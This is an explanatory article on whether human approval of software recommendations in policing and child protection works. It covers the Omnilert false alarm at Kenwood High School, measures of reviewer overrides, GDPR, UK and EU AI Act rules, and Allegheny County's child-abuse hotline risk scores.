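# Human authorisation of automated recommendations in policing and child protection

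## What human authorisation is and how to measure whether it matters

Human authorisation of automated recommendations means that a named person must approve what software recommends before an organisation acts on it. Police forces and child-protection agencies rely on it when they use software that scores the risk to a child, matches a face against a list, flags an image or drafts a record. Such software is called a *decision-support system* when a person formally makes the decision. Rules usually require that person's approval before an organisation investigates, makes an arrest or shares information with another agency.

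A person's presence in the process guarantees little. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which is the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it is active and improves decisions, rather than being a formality. When a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the paper treats the process as automated in effect and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. Laws have their own tests for when a person's involvement counts. The empirical question underlying them is whether reviewers change what the software recommends and whether those changes are for the better.

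### One alert, followed to its end

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a gun-detection system that scans camera images from schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a sixteen-year-old holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the school system's safety department review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody takes any further action. The superintendent at the time also said, in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that a human has to verify the threat before police can respond.

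Several people could have stopped this alert, beginning with the vendor's staff. Four students who later sued allege in their complaint that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, approved it and forwarded it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has yet ruled on the complaint. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the county police, The Baltimore Banner reported, citing an inquiry by the state's inspector general for education.

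The procedure worked at the next stage, the safety department's review. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety had looked at the image and cancelled the alert.

The school's principal had also received it, as a text message. She opened the link, enlarged the image and missed the cancellation, which the inspector general thought was easy to do on a phone screen. She told investigators that she tried to contact safety staff. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer attached to the school. He could have checked with the safety department, but it was after school hours and he called the local precinct. The precinct could also have checked, and an officer from the same police force had just helped to cancel the alert. The first police arrived at 7:23. According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn,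 ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

Human authorisation in the strict sense is a named person's approval *without which the next step may not happen*. At Kenwood, the next step happened without that approval. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the system "operated as designed", which seems right in a narrow sense, since a person reviewed the image and reached the correct answer in about two minutes. But the alert had also gone to a dozen other people "for awareness", and at least one of them could contact the police directly. Requiring one person's approval does little if others can act on the alert without it.

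### Before the step, after it, and over the system as a whole

The safety department's action at 7:05 was authorisation, which comes before a step is taken. The inspector general's inquiry was review, which comes after. It could produce findings and recommendations but could not undo the handcuffing. The inquiry also included some monitoring, which examines the system's record over many cases. It found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which called for notifying the police.

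People often call all of these activities "oversight", although they protect against different things. The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Sampling, in which staff check a subset of decisions already carried out, takes far less work in a high-volume service, but harm may have occurred by the time anyone looks, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no check. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, such as a camera that produces most of the false alarms, but it doesn't stop a false alarm from affecting the person in front of the camera.

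It also matters what is being approved. *Escalation* means moving a case to a more intrusive step or to another agency. The two are rather different, since in the first an agency acts on a person, by stopping, searching, investigating or arresting them, while in the second it passes information about them to someone else. At Kenwood, information was passed on first. According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot to the school officer, who forwarded it to the police.

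An agency can end an action it has taken, even if the damage lasts (the student was in therapy weeks later, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner), but information is harder to recall once it has been shared. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* paraphrases the inspector general as finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once law enforcement is involved. The automated cancellation went to the alert's original recipients, but a forwarded screenshot does not update when an alert is cancelled. It seems to follow that sending a record to another agency should require its own approval, even when nobody has yet decided to act on it.

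### Defaults, overrides and two opposite failures

The *default* is what happens to a case if the reviewer does nothing. Under the Baltimore County procedure, an alert that nobody validates should go no further. Other agencies set the opposite default. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a worker needs a supervisor's approval to *screen out* a report with a very high score, meaning to leave it uninvestigated. A tired or hurried reviewer therefore misses dangers under the first arrangement and lets unnecessary investigations go ahead under the second.

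An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Reviewers can go wrong by overriding too little or too much.

*Automation bias* is following a system's output despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where a person acts on a mistaken recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no flag. *Algorithm aversion* is disregarding a system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

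Both terms describe behaviour without explaining its cause. The principal's call fits the definition of automation bias, since the information that the alert was wrong was on her phone. But the way the message appeared on the screen is the more likely explanation, and telling her to trust machines less would not have fixed that. No one can diagnose either failure from how often a reviewer agrees with the software, because a reviewer with automation bias and a careful reviewer of very good software would both agree with it almost every time.

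### Three measures

Suppose a system makes N recommendations, each a yes or a no, and W of them are wrong. The reviewer changes C of the wrong ones (catches) and F of the right ones (false overrides). Then:

- override rate = (C + F) / N
- error-catching rate = C / W
- false override rate = F / (N − W)

Suppose W of the automated yes/no recommendations are wrong. If reviewers correct C of them by reversing the answer, and introduce F new errors by reversing recommendations that were right, W − C + F errors remain after review.

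Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewer A changes 50 recommendations, all of which were wrong. Reviewer B changes 50 picked at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, B catches about 5 errors and makes about 45 correct recommendations wrong.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
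| Errors caught | 0 | 50 | about 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 0 | about 45 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Error-catching rate | 0% | 50% | about 5% |
| False override rate | 0% | 0% | about 5% |
| Errors left | 100 | 50 | about 140 |

An agency that reports only the override rate would describe A and B identically. Yet compared with following the software without human review, A halves the number of errors and B increases it by 40%.

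Review reduces the number of errors only if C is larger than F. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the error-catching rate times p must exceed the false override rate times (1 − p). When 10% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer's error-catching rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate for review to reduce errors. At 1% wrong, it has to be more than ninety-nine times as high. More accurate software therefore requires a more discerning reviewer, and adding a person does not always provide an extra safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes reducing the risks that human intervention introduces among the aims of oversight.

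Experiments have found behaviour similar to Reviewer B's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right on 75% of trials, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Across four ways of presenting the advice, the share of trials on which participants followed right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest presentation to 66.9% with the fullest. Both figures are below the 75% that a participant would have scored by accepting all the advice. The gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, with no detectable improvement in catching its mistakes. The combined score hid this, which separate rates for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice would have shown.

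Other researchers use related terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is roughly 100% minus the error-catching rate, and the under-reliance rate is roughly the false override rate. These equivalences are approximate because studies count cases differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's, which requires recording the user's answer before they see the recommendation.

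The arithmetic counts all errors equally, although some are more serious than others in this field. If each Omnilert alert counts as a recommendation to call the police, more than 99% of the recommendations were wrong on the inspector general's figure. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would catch 100% of these errors, and the few errors left would be cancelled alerts about real guns. The false override rate, also 100%, would reveal the problem, but the override rate and the error total would not. A high override rate is therefore no more reassuring than a low one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading such rates alongside reviews of individual cases.

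### Why the true answer is often missing

An agency can compute the override rate from its own log. The other two measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and often nobody does.

Officials cancelled the Kenwood alert, but the procedure failed and police searched the students anyway, which confirmed the officials' judgement. Such confirmation is unusual because a cancelled alert normally leads to no search, so a correct cancellation cannot be told apart from a mistaken one unless the danger later becomes apparent. Even the figure of under 1% is presumably based on reviewers' judgements of what they saw in the images.

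| System recommends | Reviewer | What the agency usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Agrees | Whether there was something to find |
| Investigate | Overrides | Nothing: a catch and a false override look alike |
| Leave alone | Agrees | Nothing: a sound decision and a missed danger look alike |
| Leave alone | Overrides | Whether there was something to find |

In what statisticians call the *selective labels* problem, a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of a judge who refuses bail and never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out the same problem in child protection, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only among the reports that staff screened in.

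Cases with known outcomes aren't enough to evaluate a reviewer, because the same records can fit a sharp reviewer of mediocre software or a useless reviewer of good software. In the worked example, all 1,000 recommendations are "investigate". Reviewer A overrides 50 and lets 950 through, and investigators find that 50 of the 950 were unfounded. If all of A's overrides were correct, the software made 100 errors and A caught half of them. But if the software made only about 53 errors and A picked 50 cases to override at random, investigators would still find about 50 unfounded cases among the 950.

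Investigation does not always settle whether a recommendation was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues separate diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that people could in principle find out now, from prognostic tasks, which concern what someone will do or suffer in future. Checking whether a student is holding a gun is a diagnostic task, and a search gives the answer. Judging whether a child would come to harm if left alone is prognostic, and the investigation may itself change what happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that working out what a particular person detained before trial would have done if free requires assumptions that the data cannot supply.

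Experts can partly solve this problem by judging the unresolved cases afterwards. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a medical study, uses such judgements but accepts that they are imperfect guesses at what would have happened. The experts may also share the reviewers' blind spots. An occasional accident also helps, as when a technical fault in Allegheny County displayed miscalculated scores for a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues could then compare workers' responses to faulty and sound scores, although even a correctly calculated score is only a forecast about a child.

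For diagnostic tasks, an agency can also plant cases whose answers it knows. Airport X-ray screening does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells operators whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the technique mainly for keeping operators alert. An agency could also use it to measure an error-catching rate and, by planting harmless items, a false override rate, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

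## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the British public sector, data-protection law requires organisations to carry out human review, and whether a decision counts as "solely automated" also depends on that review. If a police force or social work agency can show that a person reviewed a decision, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply, so it matters how much the reviewer has to do. The older statutes barely address this, and regulators, courts and newer laws have been filling the gap.

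### The EU rules on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of personal data in the EU, including by child-protection agencies. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from their data, for example by giving them a risk score. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

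When police process data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an *adverse* legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

Neither article defines "solely", but regulators have long rejected the literal reading, under which an officer who clicked "approve" on every alert without opening it would satisfy both. In 2019 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised its own guidance and that of its EU counterparts: reviewers should not apply recommendations routinely, need the "authority and competence" to go against them, and have to weigh up and interpret the system's output.

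Some narrower laws are more specific. The EU directive on airline passenger data requires a person to review each automated match before it goes to the police or another authority. EU rules on scanning private messages have also called for human oversight. In American search law, whether police need a warrant to open a flagged file can depend on whether a company's employee has already looked at it.

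Breaches of Article 22 can lead to large fines, at least for companies. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, as the law firm Hunton reported in *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. The authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without meaningful human involvement. Uber could have had staff review these decisions, but the authority held that such a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has appealed.

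### When the score is the decision

Uber both ran the software and acted on its output. In policing and child protection, one organisation often produces the score and another acts on it, which makes it harder to say who took the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this division of labour in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments and sends the result to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

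In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of the article. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ would have rights against the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not against SCHUFA, the agency that did. The ruling did not make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

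Suppose a hospital's software scores injuries for signs of abuse and sends the results to a child-protection agency, which opens an investigation almost every time the score is high. Under the Court's reasoning, the hospital's score might count as the decision, even though a social worker signed the form opening the investigation. This extrapolates from a ruling about contracts. Applying the ruling to police extrapolates further because police fall under the Directive, although Article 11 of the Directive also uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing".

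The test of whether an agency draws strongly on a score is hard to apply. The obvious evidence is that its reviewers frequently agree with the score, but this does not show how carefully they worked. To defend itself, an agency would need to show what its reviewers looked at besides the score, and cases in which that evidence led them to a different answer.

### The British test since February 2026

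British police used to work under a rule much like Article 11. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Law enforcement processing* (2018), barred a force from taking a significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule on 5 February 2026. Under sections 50A to 50D of the amended 2018 Act, a force may now take such a decision if it tells the person about it and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The force still may not base such a decision even partly on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. Similar provisions in the UK GDPR apply to a council's children's services.

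A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament put the regulators' word "meaningful" into the statute without defining it. The only guidance is that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This should count against an agency whose staff have little to go on except a risk score. Ministers can also make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to set a demanding standard or to declare a cursory check sufficient.

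Police have an exemption that the UK GDPR provisions lack. A force may withhold the safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime, but it must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable" with meaningful human involvement. The human check therefore comes after the decision. That may do little harm where the force can reverse what it has done, but reconsidering a stop and search the next morning would only review something the person had already been through.

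The test for the intelligence services is looser still. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision seems to fall outside this definition even if nobody uses the opportunity.

The most detailed account of "meaningful" is in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. It expects the reviewer to:

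- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

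The ICO has illustrated failures of this test in recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO engaged with believed they were using automated tools to support decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions. In its case study, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button for each one.

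Human involvement can therefore be meaningful for some people and absent for others in the same process. This is also true when a child-protection team discusses every high-scoring report but closes low-scoring ones at a glance. It is less clear whether the law would treat those closures as significant decisions. Closing a report is good news for the parents, but for a child in danger it may be the most serious decision the agency could make. The ICO's draft says that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for children at risk.

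None of this guidance is binding on police. The ICO states in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the draft covers only the UK GDPR, and it refers police to a separate guide. That guide, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is under review and still describes the law as it stood before 2026. It says that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must analyse it carefully, considering all the available input and output data. It also says that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are rare in law enforcement. The recruitment findings are a reason to be wary of that claim, since most employers would have said the same about their own decisions.

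According to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, regulations that came into force in May 2026 require the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 and is now responsible for writing the code, which is not expected to take effect until 2027.

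### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, whether a decision is solely automated or a person takes the final decision.

Article 14 applies mainly to the maker, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

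A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would reject half of all wrong matches and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. If their judgements are independent, a quarter of the wrong matches get past both, and about 10% of the right ones are lost. But two people comparing the same pair of photographs will tend to be misled by the same lookalikes. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may also add very little, which is why it matters that the two verify it separately.

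Police may not have to follow the two-person rule, which does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception covers the setting in which a mistaken match is most likely to lead to an arrest. Where a country uses the exception, the general duties in Articles 14 and 26 still apply.

For some biometric searches the Act also requires approval from outside the police:

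| | Live identification in public places (Article 5) | Searches of recorded material (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing a grave and specific threat, locating suspects in listed serious crimes | Targeted searches for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation; searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person are banned |
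| Who authorises | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review |
| When | Before use; in an emergency, police must apply within 24 hours | Before use, or within 48 hours |
| If the authority refuses | Police stop and delete the data and results | Police stop and delete the linked personal data |
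| Main exception | None beyond emergencies, but national law must first permit such use | Initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence |

The exception for initial identification seems to cover one of the most obvious uses, identifying an unknown face in a recording of a crime. In both columns, the court or authority approves the use of the system but does not examine the matches it produces, so the authorisation does not protect against mistaking a lookalike for the person sought. For that protection, the Act relies on the reviewers and on a rule in both articles that police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Here too, "solely" appears without a definition.

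The restrictions on live identification have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rest has yet to start. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in service comply.

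Annex III does not name child-protection screening. The nearest entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. An agency that scores families to decide who receives support might fall under it, but deciding whether to investigate a family is hard to describe as an eligibility decision. Another entry covers systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when they are used by or on behalf of police or other law-enforcement bodies. The same score about the same child could therefore be high-risk when police use it but unlisted when a social worker does. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but until it adds this one, European families under investigation probably have to rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

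### Six elements

Taken together, these tests come down to six things that a reviewer or their employer needs. The table shows where each requirement comes from.

| Element | GDPR Article 22 and Directive Article 11 | UK statute | ICO guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the output | Only in regulators' guidance | Not spelled out | Yes | Yes |
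| Competence | Only in regulators' guidance | Not spelled out | Yes | Yes, with training |
| Information | Only in regulators' guidance | Not spelled out | Yes, the relevant data and factors | Yes, about the system and how to interpret its output |
| Time | No | No | Review before the decision applies, with no minimum length | No, unless "support" includes it |
| A real possibility of another outcome | Implied by SCHUFA | Implied by "meaningful" | Yes | Yes, the reviewer can override |
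| A record | Not in these articles | Not in these sections | Recommended | Yes, automatic logs |

The texts in the table are weakest on review time. An agency could give a trained and fully authorised reviewer twenty seconds per case without clearly breaching any of them, although a court might well decide that such a review was not meaningful. The texts are also weak on records. For biometric matches, the AI Act requires logs that identify the people who verified the result, but these logs don't explain why they approved it. None of the texts requires reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. An agency would need that record to find out whether the software had changed anyone's mind.

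All six elements describe the conditions of review. None of these laws requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, or requires an agency to measure the share they catch. An agency can therefore comply fully even if its reviewers make its decisions worse.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The 2025 EDPS paper explains how this can happen. It lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it describes as mistaken, and states that it does not offer a legal interpretation.

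Two assumptions about the technology are that a system will encounter only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when something unusual comes up. But a system may carry on even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a way to defer.

Another seven are about people and systems working together:

- automation does not influence human judgement
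- no decision is automated as long as a person supervises
- the people supervising have the authority to decide
- a human and a machine together do better than either alone
- reviewers have workable means of overriding the system
- transparency and explanations improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings

The paper pairs each assumption with a case or study. In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when given wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, which is the first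 row of the table, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets and many staff processed the notices without a proper review. The six legal elements do not cover intentions or incentives. A police force that rewards officers for arrests, or an agency that punishes social workers only for leaving a child with the family, can undermine its reviewers without changing their authority or training.

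These examples show that each failure happens, but not how often, and some are weaker evidence than others. The paper presents HART, Durham Constabulary's tool for sorting suspects by risk of reoffending, as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendation, but frequent agreement alone cannot show automation bias.

Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and provide effective oversight on that basis. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling in the form of a management rule. Its advantage is that an agency can adopt it without waiting for a court to decide whether its staff drew "strongly" on a score.

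### Do these rules make matters worse?

The EDPS wants to fix human oversight, but Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments should stop treating it as the main protection. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on the public sector's use of algorithms. Twenty, all proposed or enacted legislation, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Others put more emphasis on the official's discretion or require human input to be meaningful.

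He finds that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect of them, and he argues that requiring it anyway does harm. If a human check makes an algorithm acceptable, an agency can adopt a faulty or contested tool by adding a reviewer, and the public gains a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency's leaders can shift the blame onto the official who approved the output. The rule then does harm even if individual reviewers do none, because without it the agency might have had to defend the tool itself.

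Green proposes *institutional* oversight in two stages, rather than leaving decisions to algorithms or banning governments from using them. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decision-making and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency may not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even if a person reviews its recommendations. The agency then publishes the justification and cannot use the tool until the public has reviewed and approved it.

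I think the best reply is that the first step is too general, leaving aside how much the research has moved on.

A reviewer's ability to catch a system's mistakes depends on having evidence the system lacks. The staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert could see in the image that there was no gun, but a social worker has no comparable way to check a forecast of harm to a child. Green's pessimism fits forecasts much better than questions that somebody can settle by looking.

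Institutional approval also cannot replace the review of individual cases. A public hearing can establish that a gun detector is accurate enough to install, but an approved detector can still mistake a bag of crisps for a gun. Without a reviewer, each such error directly affects the person it concerns. Approval could create its own false security if the public endorsed a tool based on a vendor's test results.

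This reply does little to refute Green's second step. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, on live facial recognition in South Wales, the English Court of Appeal likewise refused to accept an officer's check of each match as a substitute for finding out whether the software was biased. Green's demand for evidence also allows an agency to keep the reviewer, provided it can show that the reviewer helps, as his first stage would require. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which at present can assume that review works until a scandal suggests otherwise.

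Before a public body first uses most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the AI Act requires it to assess their impact on fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for human oversight. But the body does not have to show that those arrangements catch errors, and nobody outside it has to approve the assessment before the system goes live. The Act puts the registration details of police systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

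## Child-abuse hotline scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has published much of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. Since August 2016, its Department of Human Services (DHS) has used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports to its child-abuse hotline. The county spent $1,185,424 on developing the tool, including $310,000 for an evaluation by Stanford University. When a fault made the software display wrong scores, the county let researchers study how its staff had responded.

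### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. Staff have a choice only about reports of other risks, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool is there to help with these. In 2017 they made up 11,751 of the hotline's 15,768 reports, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Each one goes through four steps:

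1. A call screener takes the details, adds everyone in the household to the record and looks them up in the county's databases.
2. The screener clicks a button to generate a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. Staff have to do this before they finalise a decision.
3. The screener recommends investigating, not investigating, or sending someone to see whether an investigation is warranted.
4. A supervisor makes the decision.

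This typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. The investigator who then visits the family never sees the score.

The software draws on linked records from 21 sources, including past child-protection reports, publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, and bookings in the county jail. It scores every child in the household and displays only the highest result. The first version used two models. One predicted whether a court would place the child in care within two years if the county investigated, and the other whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the example of a household where an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for a new report, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees only the 15.

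In November 2018 the county dropped the model that predicted new reports, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only whether a judge will remove the child from home within two years. The county's current web page describes this as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but removal is not the same as harm, since some children suffer harm that nobody reports and judges can remove children who would have been safe at home.

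DHS argues that removal is reasonably independent of the agency, since a judge orders it and every party has a lawyer. But a case normally reaches the judge only after the agency has investigated, so the agency's past choices still affect what the model learned to predict. Hospital records offer some reassurance, since children with a placement score of 20 went to hospital for self-inflicted injury or attempted suicide at a rate of 0.65%, against 0.03% for those who scored 1.

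The score is informative but imprecise. Given one investigated child whom a court later placed in care and one whom it did not, the original model would have ranked the first higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DHS first published a higher figure, then corrected it. The argument for using the model anyway was that staff seemed to be doing badly without it. They investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, only 1% of which led to a placement, but did not investigate about one in four of the highest-risk children.

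### A default in each direction

Under the original rules, a placement score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could decide not to investigate the family if a supervisor approved. Only the placement model triggered this rule, so staff did not need approval when a displayed score of 19 came from the other model.

Two protocols replaced the rule on 29 November 2018. Allegheny County DHS described them as follows in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024):

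| | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the household | 18 to 20 | 1 to 12 |
| Ages | At least one child under 16 | Every child 7 or older |
| What the screener sees | The label, without a number | The label, without a number |
| Default | Investigate | Do not investigate |
| Who can override it | A supervisor | A supervisor |

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), the second Stanford evaluation, gives the high-risk age limit as 16 or under. It also reports that the low-risk protocol was much narrower until 26 October 2019, covering only scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least 12. For all other reports, staff see the score and no default applies. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no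 thresholds, so the 2024 description is the best guide to the current rules.

The old rule made it harder for staff to decide against investigating a high-scoring family. The protocols set a default decision that stands unless a supervisor changes it. If the supervisor does nothing, a high-risk family is investigated and a low-risk one is not, so inattention can now cause either an unnecessary investigation or a failure to investigate when one is needed. The protocols covered about a third of the children in the reports that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, a quarter under the high-risk protocol and 9% under the low-risk one. Staff see a label instead of the number, so they can't tell a borderline 18 from a 20.

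Some screeners interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required, according to a summary by Allegheny County DHS. They did not know which data went into the score, and staff sometimes reran it with slightly different details to learn how it worked.

### How often staff followed the default, and what it changed

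De-Arteaga and colleagues found that between August 2016 and December 2017, staff investigated 66% of the reports that the software flagged as mandatory screen-ins. Staff followed the default more often under the later protocols. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that staff investigated 82% of high-risk cases and 19% of low-risk ones. By their counts, staff departed from the default in 1,267 of 6,854 cases, or about 18%.

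Some of the apparent rise in agreement comes from differences in what the studies counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted reports and left out families already under investigation, because the screener had no decision to make about them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted each child separately and included families with open cases. Since July 2019 the county has investigated nearly all new reports about these families, which raises the investigation rate regardless of the score.

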